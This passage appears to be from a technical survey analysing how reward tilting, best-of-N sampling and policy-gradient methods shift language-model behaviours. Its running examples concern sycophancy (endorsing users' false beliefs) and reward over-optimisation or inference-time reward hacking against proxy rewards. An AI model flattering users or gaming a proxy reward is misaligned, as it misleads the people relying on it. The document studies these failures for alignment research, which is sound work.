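Agreement peaks at 0.330 when β is 0.31 and returns to its base rate near β = 0.55. At the peak, the average reward of correcting responses under the tilt has risen to 1, the same as for agreeing ones, so the covariance is zero. At higher β, it is negative.

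The high-scoring corrections make up 3.5% of base responses, but the tilt multiplies their probability by exp(5β) before rescaling, while it multiplies the probability of agreeing responses by only exp(β). At β = 1, this gives weights of 5.19 for the high-scoring corrections and 0.82 for all agreeing responses together. More generally, a response with base probability η and reward r has weight η·exp(βr), which reaches 1 at β = log(1/η)/r. A rare response can therefore matter at a small β if its reward is high enough.

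As β grows without limit, the average of g approaches its average among the responses with the highest reward. Here those responses all correct the user, so agreement goes to 0. In the original four-response example, the highest-scoring response is the warm agreement, so agreement goes to 1. If the covariance is positive but the feature is less common among the top-scoring responses than under the base policy, the feature's average must first rise and later fall below its starting value.

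Small samples can miss the upper tail. A sample of 20 responses from the base policy has a 49% chance of containing none of the high-scoring corrections, and agreement would then appear to rise at every β. Shapira and colleagues also plot the scores of real reward models, and the distributions for agreeing and correcting responses are skewed differently, so the problem could arise in practice.

A reward with only two values, such as pass or fail, can't cause a reversal on a single prompt. All passing responses gain probability in the same proportion, so tilting only raises the pass rate, and the average of g moves towards its average among passing responses. The size of the linear prediction can still be wrong. At β = 1, with rewards of 0 and 1, the actual change in the average of g is 0.92 times the prediction if the base pass rate is 50%, 1.47 times if it is 10% and 0.67 times if it is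 90%. Because this factor depends on the pass rate, which differs between prompts, the average change over many prompts can be in the opposite direction to the prediction.

### Proxy rewards that help at first and harm later

When g is the true value V of a response and r is a proxy for it, such a reversal is called over-optimisation. If slight tilting helps, the expected value of V stops rising at the strength where Cov_β(V, r) reaches zero and turns negative. This would never happen if V and r were jointly normal, because a positive covariance would stay positive. Over-optimisation along an exact tilt therefore shows that the relationship between proxy and true value is different among high-scoring responses than among typical ones.

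Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turned the zero-covariance condition into a method for choosing the strength. One of the procedures they study, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and selects one with probability proportional to the exponential of the product of its score and an inverse temperature. After they convert proxy scores to percentiles, the best inverse temperature is one at which the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected responses. Their algorithm finds it from a sample of responses with both scores, which requires collecting true-reward labels once, before deployment.

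Tests of the method used responses from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and small proxy models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, and choosing the right optimisation strength kept it at its peak. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimise. In a simpler test, the proxy equalled the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when this affected only the top 5%, the tuned method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with 50 or more samples.

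The average true reward can have more than one turning point as the strength β increases, contrary to a theorem that Khalaf and colleagues state for any bounded true reward and any exponential family. Suppose proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have base probabilities 0.8, 0.19, 0.00999 and 0.00001, and the true rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The average true reward then rises, falls and rises again, from 0.19 at β = 0 to 0.51 at β = 2, 0.22 at β = 5 and 0.96 at β = 10. The theorem's proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with β.

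The conclusion does hold if the average true value at each level of proxy reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. This condition is plausible for a proxy that is reliable on ordinary responses and misleading on extreme ones. But in general, finding one peak does not guarantee that there are no others.

A better proxy should postpone the decline, and Aouad and colleagues studied how much more data this takes. In their theoretical model, the largest useful KL divergence grows in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and the largest achievable gain grows as √log M. They tested the prediction about gain by training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a 500-fold range over which √log M grows by only 40%. For the smallest proxy model, a linear fit in √log M explained 99%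 of the variation in peak true reward under both tilting and best-of-N, while a linear fit in M explained only about 57%. A linear fit in log M did almost as well for that proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula.

Labelling ordinary base responses can be a very inefficient way to find the errors that matter. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model whose output is bad with probability ε, spread evenly over K different bad outputs, each of which the proxy overrates. They assume that each label corrects the proxy only on the labelled output. With ε = 0.001, K = 1,000 and an excess proxy reward of 1 for bad outputs, their theorem implies that even after 1.8 million labels on base samples, a tilt at β = 12 would, with at least 95% probability, produce bad outputs at least 66% of the time. They propose sampling instead from a distribution that covers the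 tilts of all rewards close to the proxy. About 20,000 labels are then enough to correct every bad output with the same confidence. Real corrections usually generalise to similar outputs, so the difference in labels needed should be smaller in practice.

### Comparison with the distances in real training

Developers rarely report a β that is comparable across reward models, but they often report the KL divergence from the base model. For an exact tilt, the KL divergence is at most β²R²/8, so the bound on the linear error is never smaller than the KL divergence. The bound may still be useful at 0.01 nats, but at 0.4 nats it allows an error of at least 0.4 in a probability, so it guarantees little. *ExpBoN* (2026) introduces a method for sampling approximately from a tilt and gives a looser limit on the KL divergence of the method's output, the smaller of ½β²R² and the logarithm of the number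 of samples.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports KL divergences for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter language model, after training on a series of tasks. Training on an arithmetic puzzle with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, gave a divergence of 0.376 on that puzzle and between 0.040 and 0.052 on three other tasks. With evolution strategies, which apply random changes to the model's parameters and give more weight to those that score well, the divergence on the puzzle was 0.206. The divergence with evolution strategies reached 2.5 on a science task later in the series, although the three runs differed greatly.

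If these figures are nats per response, we can compare them with tilts of the same divergence. In the four-response example, the linear prediction captures 77% of the rise in agreement at a divergence of 0.05 (β = 0.45) and 61% at 0.375 (β = 1.31). In the reversal example, agreement peaks at 0.096 nats and is back at its base rate by 0.48 nats, so it is already falling at 0.375 nats. The first-order prediction would then be a fair guide to behaviour on the tasks the model did not train on, but a doubtful one on the puzzle itself.

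Many training programs report the average KL divergence per token rather than the divergence over the whole response. An average of 0.01 nats per token is 5 nats over a 500-token response, which is far beyond the range where the base covariance reliably predicts the size, or even the sign, of the change in behaviour. Anyone using a published KL figure to judge the prediction needs to know whether it is per token or per response.

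Even if each stage of training produces only a small divergence, the first-order prediction may not stay accurate if the stages add up. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) considers training in rounds, where the KL penalty in each round is measured from the previous round's model. If the reward stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum, the total inverse temperature grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

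In the reversal example, each round of β = 0.05 would look harmless, since even the first has a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats. Agreement would peak after the sixth round and fall below its base rate by the twelfth, while someone relying on the original covariance would expect agreement to rise throughout. Sampling from the current model and remeasuring the covariance after every round would reveal the reversal after round seven.

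## How the identity carries over to best-of-N and gradient training

Developers usually pick the best of several samples or adjust a network's parameters in small steps, rather than tilting the policy exactly. With some of these procedures, the initial change in behaviour is proportional to its covariance with reward. With others, it depends on a different covariance, which can have the opposite sign.

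### Other reweightings and other penalties

Suppose a procedure multiplies each response's probability by w(βr) and rescales, where w is a smooth function with w(0) = 1. For small β the multiplier is about 1 + w′(0)·βr, and after rescaling it is about 1 + w′(0)·β(r − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward under the base policy. The average of g therefore changes at the rate w′(0)·Cov₀(g, r) at β = 0. To first order, the choice of w only rescales β by w′(0).

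The simplest case is π₀·(1 + β(r − r̄)), which needs no rescaling because r − r̄ averages to zero. Under this policy the average of g is E₀[g] + β·Cov₀(g, r), so the linear prediction is exact. The formula stops giving valid probabilities when a multiplier becomes negative, which in the four-response example happens above β = 1.11. At β = 1 the four probabilities are 0.42, 0.01, 0.55 and 0.02.

This policy also solves an optimisation problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) tabulates the optimal policies when a divergence other than KL measures the distance from the base policy π₀. For the Pearson χ² divergence, which is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under π₀, the optimal policy is the linear reweighting with β/2 in place of β.

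Both penalties are f-divergences, which have the form E₀[f(π/π₀)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives the optimal policy for a broad class of them as

π = π₀·(f′)⁻¹(β(r − λ)),

where λ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. As β goes to zero, π/π₀ goes to 1, so the argument β(r − λ) must go to f′(1). Writing it as f′(1) + β(r − c), we get π/π₀ ≈ 1 + β(r − c)/f″(1), and this averages to 1 only if c is close to r̄. The initial rate is therefore Cov₀(g, r)/f″(1). The divisor is 1 for the KL divergence, 2 for Pearson χ² and ½ for the squared Hellinger distance. Changing the penalty speeds up or slows down every feature by the same factor.

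Some image generators, which turn noise into an image by following a learned velocity, learn from essentially only the first-order term. In *DiffusionNFT as Taylor Approximation*, Liu (2026) analyses a training method whose ideal solution is the original velocity plus a multiple of that velocity's conditional covariance with the reward. Liu proves that this covariance is the derivative, at zero tilting strength, of the velocity that would generate the tilted distribution. The approximation is good when the reward is nearly constant. Liu also notes that the released code weights the training loss adaptively, so the correspondence is no longer exact.

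### Best-of-N depends on rank

Let U(y) be the reward rank of response y, meaning the probability that a fresh response from the base policy scores no higher than y. Assume for now that two responses never tie. If y is one of N samples, it wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1). Since y could be any of the N samples,

π_N(y) = N·π₀(y)·U(y)^(N−1).

Without ties, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy, so the average of U^(N−1) is 1/N. Hence

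E_N[g] − E₀[g] = N·E₀[g·U^(N−1)] − E₀[g] = N·Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

Shapira and colleagues prove this formula, which is exact for every N and depends on the reward only through its rank. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out that any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the objective of their training version of best-of-N unchanged. For example, squaring a set of positive rewards can change the reward covariance a great deal, but best-of-N still picks the same responses.

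Best-of-N is still an exponential tilt, with reward log U and inverse temperature N − 1, because U^(N−1) = exp((N − 1)·log U). If N could rise continuously from 1, the average of g would initially change at the rate Cov₀(g, log U).

In practice, the smallest increase in N, from 1 to 2, is already a sizeable step. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines. At N = 2 it gives 0.193 nats, about 80 times the divergence of the tilt at β = 0.1 in the four-response example.

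Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that best-of-N exactly matches a tilt by the original reward only if r = b + ((N − 1)/β)·log U for some constant b. This means the gap between the reward and its maximum b is exponentially distributed. They also prove that the KL divergence per token between the two methods goes to zero as responses get longer, if the reward is a sum of local contributions along the text and N grows exponentially with length.

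### A case where the signs differ

For a yes-or-no feature and N = 2, the formula has a simple form. Let p be the probability of the feature and let W be the probability that a random response with it outscores a random response without it, counting a tie as half. The selected response has the feature if both samples have it, or if one does and wins, so its probability is p² + 2p(1 − p)·W. The change is

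p(1 − p)·(2W − 1).

Under an exponential tilt, the probability p of a behaviour initially changes at a rate of p(1 − p) times the gap in mean reward between responses that show the behaviour and responses that don't. Best-of-2 sampling depends on a win rate instead of this gap. It changes p by p(1 − p)(2W − 1), where W is the probability that a random response with the behaviour has a higher reward than a random response without it. In the four-response example, W is 0.714, so best-of-2 raises the probability of agreement from 0.30 to 0.39.

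One type of response can win most comparisons with another and still have the lower average reward. Suppose that 30% of responses agree with the user and get a reward of 1. The other 70% correct the user, and each gets 50 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Corrections average 2.5, so the mean reward gap is −1.5 and the covariance is 0.21 × (−1.5) = −0.315. Agreement falls under a tilt of any positive strength. But an agreeing response beats a correcting one 95% of the time, so best-of-2 raises agreement to 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.9 = 0.489.

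| N | Agreement under best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.672 |
| 8 | 0.714 |
| 16 | 0.564 |
| 32 | 0.320 |
| 64 | 0.102 |

Agreement falls below its base rate only at N = 34, when the samples usually include one of the rare excellent corrections.

The same table applies to the reversal example in the previous section, where the best corrections earned 5 instead of 50. The order of the responses is the same, so best-of-N gives the same result in both cases, even though the covariance is +0.1575 in one and −0.315 in the other.

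The signs always agree if responses with the feature score at least as high as the others at every percentile of their respective reward distributions, and strictly higher at some. The mean reward gap is then positive, and both tilting and best-of-N make the feature more common at every strength. A researcher who plans to use best-of-N can also avoid relying on this agreement by computing the feature's covariance with reward rank instead of with reward.

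### Ties and pass-or-fail rewards

Many rewards produce ties between responses. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that with rewards such as the share of tests passed, a response's rank is not uniformly distributed, so formulas that assume a continuous reward are only approximate.

A derivation in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) handles tied rewards by drawing a percentile uniformly between 0 and 1, instead of a response, and looking up the reward at that percentile. The highest of N percentiles has density N·u^(N−1) at u, and it always gives the highest of the N rewards, even if many percentiles share a reward. A group of tied responses occupies an interval of percentiles. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it multiplies the probability of each response in the group by the average of N·u^(N−1) over that interval.

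Suppose the base policy passes a test with probability q, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Failing responses occupy the percentiles from 0 to 1 − q, and passing ones occupy the rest. Best-of-2 therefore multiplies the probability of each failing response by 1 − q and of each passing response by 2 − q. These factors equal 1 + (r − r̄), so best-of-2 is exactly the linear reweighting with β = 1. For a pass-or-fail reward, it changes the average of any feature by exactly that feature's covariance with the reward.

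Ignoring the ties would make the estimate inaccurate here. If U is the probability that another sample scores no higher, then 2·Cov₀(g, U) is 2q times the reward covariance. When q is 0.1, this is only a fifth of the true change.

### Natural gradients are tilts

Gradient training changes a policy by adjusting its parameters θ. Let the score s(y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y) with respect to θ. A small parameter change δ changes the log-probability of y by s(y)·δ, and so changes the average of g by Cov(g, s·δ). The gradient of the average reward is Cov(s, r).

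Ordinary gradient ascent takes the step δ = η·Cov(s, r), where η is a small step size. The natural gradient takes the step

δ = η·F⁻¹·Cov(s, r), where F = E[s·sᵀ]

is the Fisher information matrix. The extra factor makes the step depend on how much the probabilities change, regardless of how the parameters are scaled.

Suppose first that the policy is an unrestricted softmax, with a separate parameter θ_y for every response y and probabilities proportional to exp(θ_y). The gradient of expected reward with respect to θ_y is π(y)·(r(y) − r̄), so the full gradient is F times the vector of rewards. Multiplying by F⁻¹ recovers the rewards (F has no ordinary inverse here, but the ambiguity is only a constant added to every θ_y, which doesn't affect the policy). The natural-gradient step therefore adds η·r(y) to each θ_y. This multiplies each probability by exp(η·r(y)) before rescaling, so the step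 is an exponential tilt of strength η.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives this update for steps of any size and describes it as maximising reward minus a KL penalty measured from the current policy. Successive tilts add, so k steps of size η produce the tilt with β = kη. Training with this update therefore passes through the tilted policies even if the objective has no KL penalty. This partly justifies applying the identity to recent training methods that drop the penalty.

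When each prompt has its own parameters, a natural gradient step tilts the policy with the same strength on every prompt, however rarely the prompt appears in training. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) remarks that the Fisher matrix removes the dependence on the distribution of starting states, which for language models is the mix of prompts. Ordinary gradients keep this dependence, so they move the policy more slowly on rare prompts.

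### What the parameters can express

A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it can't change every probability independently. The natural gradient then does the best it can. The rate at which it changes log π(y) is s(y)·F⁻¹·Cov(s, r), which is the formula for the least-squares prediction of r from the scores. Call this prediction r̂, and let ĝ be the corresponding prediction of g. The average of g changes at the rate

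Cov(g, r̂) = Cov(ĝ, r̂).

The two sides are equal because the prediction error g − ĝ is uncorrelated with every combination of the scores. The natural gradient first projects the feature and the reward onto the set of changes that the parameters can make. Bibaut, Zenati and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Natural Policy Gradients*, state the projection of the reward in general form. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) traces the older idea that a limited policy responds to only part of the signal to Konda and Tsitsiklis.

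The part that drops out can determine whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose the four-response policy has a single parameter, which raises or lowers the share of some responses without changing the proportions among the rest. If h is 1 for the responses it controls and 0 for the others, agreement changes at the rate Cov(g, h)·Cov(h, r)/Var(h).

| What the parameter controls | Initial rate for agreement |
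|---|---|
| Agreeing or correcting | 0.130 |
| Share of warm agreement (A) | 0.193 |
| Share of long corrections (D) | 0.068 |
| Share of clear corrections (C) | −0.030 |
| Everything (the tilt) | 0.130 |

A clear correction earns 1, slightly more than the other responses' average of 0.8. A policy that can only adjust the share of clear corrections will increase that share, and agreement will fall. The reward covariance of 0.13 gives the wrong direction because it includes the large gain from shifting probability to A among the other three responses, a shift this policy can't make.

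The first row matches the tilt because the parameter directly controls agreement. In general, the reward covariance gives the right rate if the parameters can fully express either g or r. A large model may roughly meet this condition for a simple, common feature such as length, but that isn't a safe assumption for a subtle feature.

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) give some evidence on how much of a reward training passes on to a model. They trained 20 copies of a small language model, each on a different automatic reward, such as vocabulary diversity or readability. The changes in the models' log-probabilities varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. The training recipe may explain some of this loss, so the result doesn't isolate the limits of the model's parameters.

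### Ordinary gradients and rare behaviours

Ordinary gradient ascent favours changes that are easy to make in the parameters. The effect is clearest with two responses, one with a behaviour and one without, under a softmax policy with parameters θ₁ and θ₀. Let p be the probability of the behaviour and Δ = r₁ − r₀ the difference in reward. The average reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀, and its derivatives are

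∂/∂θ₁ = p·(r₁ − r̄) = p(1 − p)·Δ and ∂/∂θ₀ = (1 − p)·(r₀ − r̄) = −p(1 − p)·Δ.

The log-odds of the behaviour are θ₁ − θ₀, so under ordinary gradients they rise at the rate 2p(1 − p)·Δ, where p is the probability of the behaviour. Under the tilt they rise at the rate Δ, whatever p is. The probability itself changes at the rate 2p²(1 − p)²·Δ under ordinary gradients and p(1 − p)·Δ under the tilt.

With two responses, the direction of change is always the same, but the timing differs greatly when the behaviour starts out rare. The table below assumes Δ = 2 and continuous steps, with time measured as total step size.

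| Change in p | Time under the tilt | Time under ordinary gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 50% | 3.5 | 253 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The start is slow because the factor p(1 − p) is tiny while the behaviour is rare. A behaviour could therefore seem absent for most of a training run and then quickly become common.

The average change over prompts can even have opposite signs under the tilt and under ordinary gradients. Suppose a behaviour has p = 0.1 and Δ = 2 on one prompt, and p = 0.5 and Δ = −0.5 on another. The covariances are 0.18 and −0.125, so the behaviour becomes more common on average under the tilt. Ordinary gradients with separate parameters for each prompt give rates of 0.032 and −0.063, so the behaviour becomes less common on average.

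With more than two responses, ordinary gradient training can move the behaviour in the opposite direction to the covariance on a single prompt. For a softmax policy, the behaviour's rate of change is the sum of π(y)²·(g(y) − ḡ)·(r(y) − r̄), which squares the probabilities used in the covariance. In the four-response example the rate is 0.028, which has the same sign as the covariance. Splitting the warm agreement into 20 wordings, each with probability 0.01 and the same reward, leaves the covariance at 0.13 but changes the rate to −0.0015. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) calls the ordinary gradient a "warped" version of the replicator equation, the evolutionary equation that the natural gradient follows exactly.

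In a real language model, different phrasings of one idea share most of their parameters rather than having a separate parameter each, which probably makes this effect much smaller.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless, but the division gives each prompt its own strength. If we treat the step as a tilt and the groups are large, the rate for a prompt becomes

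Cov₀(g, r)/SD₀(r) = Corr₀(g, r)·SD₀(g).

Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards removes the scale of the reward and gives more weight to the covariances of prompts whose rewards hardly vary. With a pass-or-fail reward and pass rate q, the weight is 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is 2 at q = 0.5 and 4.6 at q = 0.05. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions gain weight, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division.

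Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the update for groups of realistic size. If k of G responses pass, the update is the difference between the average scores of passing and failing responses, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, so a group in which all responses pass or all fail contributes nothing. At q = 0.05 and G = 8, 66% of groups contribute nothing, and the average update is only 54% of its value for large groups. This partly cancels the extra weight on hard questions.

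These choices can determine which way a behaviour moves. Suppose half of the prompts have a pass rate of 0.5, and on those prompts, passing responses are 20 percentage points less likely than failing ones to have some feature. The other half have a pass rate of 0.05, and on those, passing responses are 70 percentage points more likely to have it.

| Procedure | Average initial rate |
|---|---|
| Reward covariance | −0.008 |
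| GRPO, very large groups | +0.026 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −0.005 |

Without the division, the group size would only multiply every prompt's rate by (G − 1)/G, which can't change the sign.

Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. The division may matter little for accuracy in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. Dropping the division, together with a change in how the loss treats length, raised accuracy by 0.003 with one random seed and 0.018 with the other. These gains are about the size of the difference between seeds. The experiment doesn't show what happened to other features.

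*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that the division also rescales a KL penalty that is part of the reward, but not one added after the division. Rescaling both leaves the balance between reward and penalty on each prompt unchanged. If the penalty is added after the division, an unrestricted policy would settle at a tilt of strength β/SD(r), with the standard deviation taken under the trained policy, so the tilt differs between prompts.

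The original form of GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, so the quantity driving the tilt within a prompt becomes (r − r̄)/length. Long failing responses therefore lose less probability than short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this explains part of the growth in response length during GRPO training.

### Shared parameters

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt, unlike tilting, changes its behaviour on others. After an ordinary gradient step on prompt x′, the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes by

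η·E[(r(x′, y′) − r̄(x′))·(s(x′, y′)·s(x, y))],

averaged over responses y′ to x′. The reward on prompt x doesn't appear anywhere in this expression. What matters is whether the scores of the two responses point in similar directions, meaning that the same parameter changes make both more likely.

Suppose one parameter raises the log-odds of agreement equally on every prompt. We train only on the Sydney question, where agreement has probability 0.3 and a mean reward gap of 0.619. A natural-gradient step raises the probability of agreement there at a rate of 0.21 × 0.619 = 0.13. On an untrained prompt where agreement has probability 0.5, it rises faster, at a rate of 0.25 × 0.619 = 0.155. Shared parameters may partly explain why OpenAI's models also came to mention goblins more often on prompts without the Nerdy instructions.

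A covariance can still describe such spillover if it is taken across policies. Suppose the model is a mixture of several complete policies and training adjusts only their weights. Under the natural gradient, the average of g on any prompt then changes at a rate equal to the covariance, across the policies, between g on that prompt and reward on the training prompts. For example, suppose half the weight is on a flatterer that agrees 80% of the time and earns a reward of 1.2 in training, and half is on a corrector that agrees 10% of the time and earns 0.8. Agreement then rises at a rate of 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.07 on every prompt, including those outside training. Sampling responses from the mixture on an untrained prompt would not reveal this, because those responses have no reward.

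Sharing parameters also affects features within a prompt. If one parameter makes answers both longer and more confident, a reward for length will raise confidence even if length and confidence were uncorrelated in the base policy's responses. The projection formula accounts for this because ĝ and r̂ can be correlated even when g and r are not.

### Tilting one token at a time

Language models choose a response token by token. Tilting each next-token distribution and rescaling it before moving on usually gives a different policy from tilting the distribution over whole responses, because the local rescaling discards information about what comes later.

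Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is "Yes" with probability 0.3 or "No" with probability 0.7, and has a reward of 0 either way. The second always has a reward of 1 after "Yes" and 0 after "No". Tilting whole responses with β = 1 raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.538. Tilting token by token leaves it at 0.3, because at each step all the options for the next token have the same reward. In general, tilting token by token replaces the total reward in the covariance with the sum of each token's reward minus its average given the text so far.

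*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to a power α and rescales, with raising the probability of whole responses to the same power. The second method is an exponential tilt with log π₀ as the reward and β = α − 1. The two methods can change a token's probability in opposite directions. Suppose the first token is either a, with probability 0.4 and one possible continuation, or b, with probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling lowers the probability of a to 0.308, because b is the more likely token. The whole-response tilt raises it to 0.816, because the one response beginning with a has probability 0.4, while each response beginning with b has probability 0.06.

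Exact token-level tilting has to look ahead. Write Z(v) for the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's completions of a partial response v. The tilted probability of the next token a is

π_β(a | v) = π₀(a | v)·Z(va)/Z(v).

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses an equivalent form. Multiplying these factors along a response cancels every Z except the first and last, leaving exp(βr)/Z(β), the ordinary tilt. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) shows that, for temperature, local and whole-response tilting coincide only when the look-ahead factor is the same for every candidate token.

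For small β, log Z(va) is approximately β times the expected final reward after choosing a. Tilting each token by that expected reward therefore gives the same initial rate as tilting whole responses, although the two policies differ at larger β. Policy-gradient training gets the look-ahead from its samples, because it credits every token with the final reward of the whole response, and the scores of the tokens add up to the score of the response. Methods that combine or adjust next-token probabilities during generation call for caution. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder, which mixes several trained models this way, only approximates the whole-response tilt.

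The identity also holds for a single token choice, with expected final reward as the feature. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, study training in which a student model imitates a teacher's next-token probabilities. Moving the student slightly towards the teacher at one position is a tilt by log(π_T/π), where π_T is the teacher's policy and π the student's. The student's expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between this log-ratio and the reward expected after each token if the student finishes the response itself. When the covariance is negative, a small step towards the teacher lowers the student's expected reward. This can happen when the teacher prefers a line of reasoning that the student can't complete. Xu and colleagues caution that the result applies to changes in the probabilities at one position, not to arbitrary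 changes in the student's parameters.

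## Sycophancy: from biased comparisons to a shift in behaviour

The identity takes the reward as given, but developers often learn the reward from people's choices between responses. The reward covariance then depends on what these raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues work out this dependence for sycophancy, from the raters' choices to the behaviour of the optimised model.

They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. The feature A is 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and a policy's sycophancy is its average probability of endorsement over these prompts. Endorsing a true belief does not count as sycophancy. On each prompt, slight tilting makes endorsement more common if endorsing responses have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. The remaining question is when raters' choices produce this gap.

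### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each response a score and predicts that a rater will prefer y to y′ with probability

P̂ = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives 0.731. Developers choose the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

Let P be the true probability that a rater prefers y to y′. With unlimited data, the average loss on this pair is

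−P·log P̂ − (1 − P)·log(1 − P̂).

This equals the entropy of the rater's choice, which doesn't depend on the scores, plus the KL divergence of the true choice probabilities from the predicted ones. The divergence is zero only when P̂ = P. So if some set of scores can reproduce every P exactly, the fit will find it, and inverting σ gives

r(y) − r(y′) = log(P/(1 − P)).

The difference in reward is the log-odds that a rater prefers y. If we independently draw an agreeing response and a correcting one from the base policy and average both sides, we find that the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response to the correcting one.

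Suppose the rewards in the four-response example came from such a fit. The table lists the four ways to pair an agreeing response with a correcting one.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Raters preferring agreement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.476 | 0.731 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.190 | 0.881 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.238 | 0.269 | −1 |
| B and D | 0.095 | 0.500 | 0 |

The average log-odds equal the mean reward gap from the first section, 0.619. Raters in this example choose the agreeing response 63% of the time.

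### Winning most comparisons is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap need not be positive even when raters usually prefer agreement, however large the majority. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a few agreeing responses that lose almost every comparison can outweigh many narrow wins.

For example, suppose that all correcting responses have the same score and that 95% of agreeing responses beat them 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.405). The other 5% endorse something dangerous and win one comparison in 10,000 (log-odds of −9.21). Agreeing responses win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are 0.95 × 0.405 − 0.05 × 9.21 = −0.075, so slight tilting makes agreement less common.

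Such a reversal requires very lopsided choices. In this example, the gap turns negative only if the dangerous responses win fewer than about one comparison in 2,200. If the ordinary agreeing responses won 90% of their comparisons instead of 60%, the dangerous ones would have to win fewer than one in 10¹⁸. No real dataset could establish a rate that low, so a reward model trained on real comparisons would probably fail to show the reversal.

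### When no score fits the raters

The gap equals the average log-odds only if one set of scores can explain all the choices. The log-odds of a over c plus those of c over d must then equal those of a over d. Real choices may break this rule, for instance because different raters care about different things, in which case the model is misspecified.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. The base policy gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is on average 0.066 lower for the agreeing responses than for the correcting ones, so slight tilting reduces agreement.

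The positive average comes from one pair. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, but b loses to c and c loses badly to d, so no score can give b such a large lead over d and still fit the other two comparisons. The fit must reproduce the overall rate at which agreeing responses beat correcting ones, because if it predicted too few wins for agreement, raising the reward of every agreeing response equally would improve it. That rate is 48.4%. For small differences in reward, the predicted probability is about one half plus a quarter of the difference, so the gap should be about 4 × (0.4837 − 0.5) = −0.065.

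They also prove a limit on how far the gap can fall below the average log-odds. If all the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the prediction is wrong by ε on average, then

mean reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee a positive gap. The guarantee weakens quickly when some choices are nearly unanimous. In the case above, δ can be at most 0.02, and the formula subtracts almost 9.

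### Do raters favour agreement?

As evidence that real raters have this bias, Shapira and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. A language model labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. A single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points.

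This result holds the other features fixed, but the mean reward gap does not. A response that endorses a false belief is also less truthful, and Sharma and colleagues found that raters reward truthfulness. The mean reward gap could therefore be negative even if raters like agreement for its own sake.

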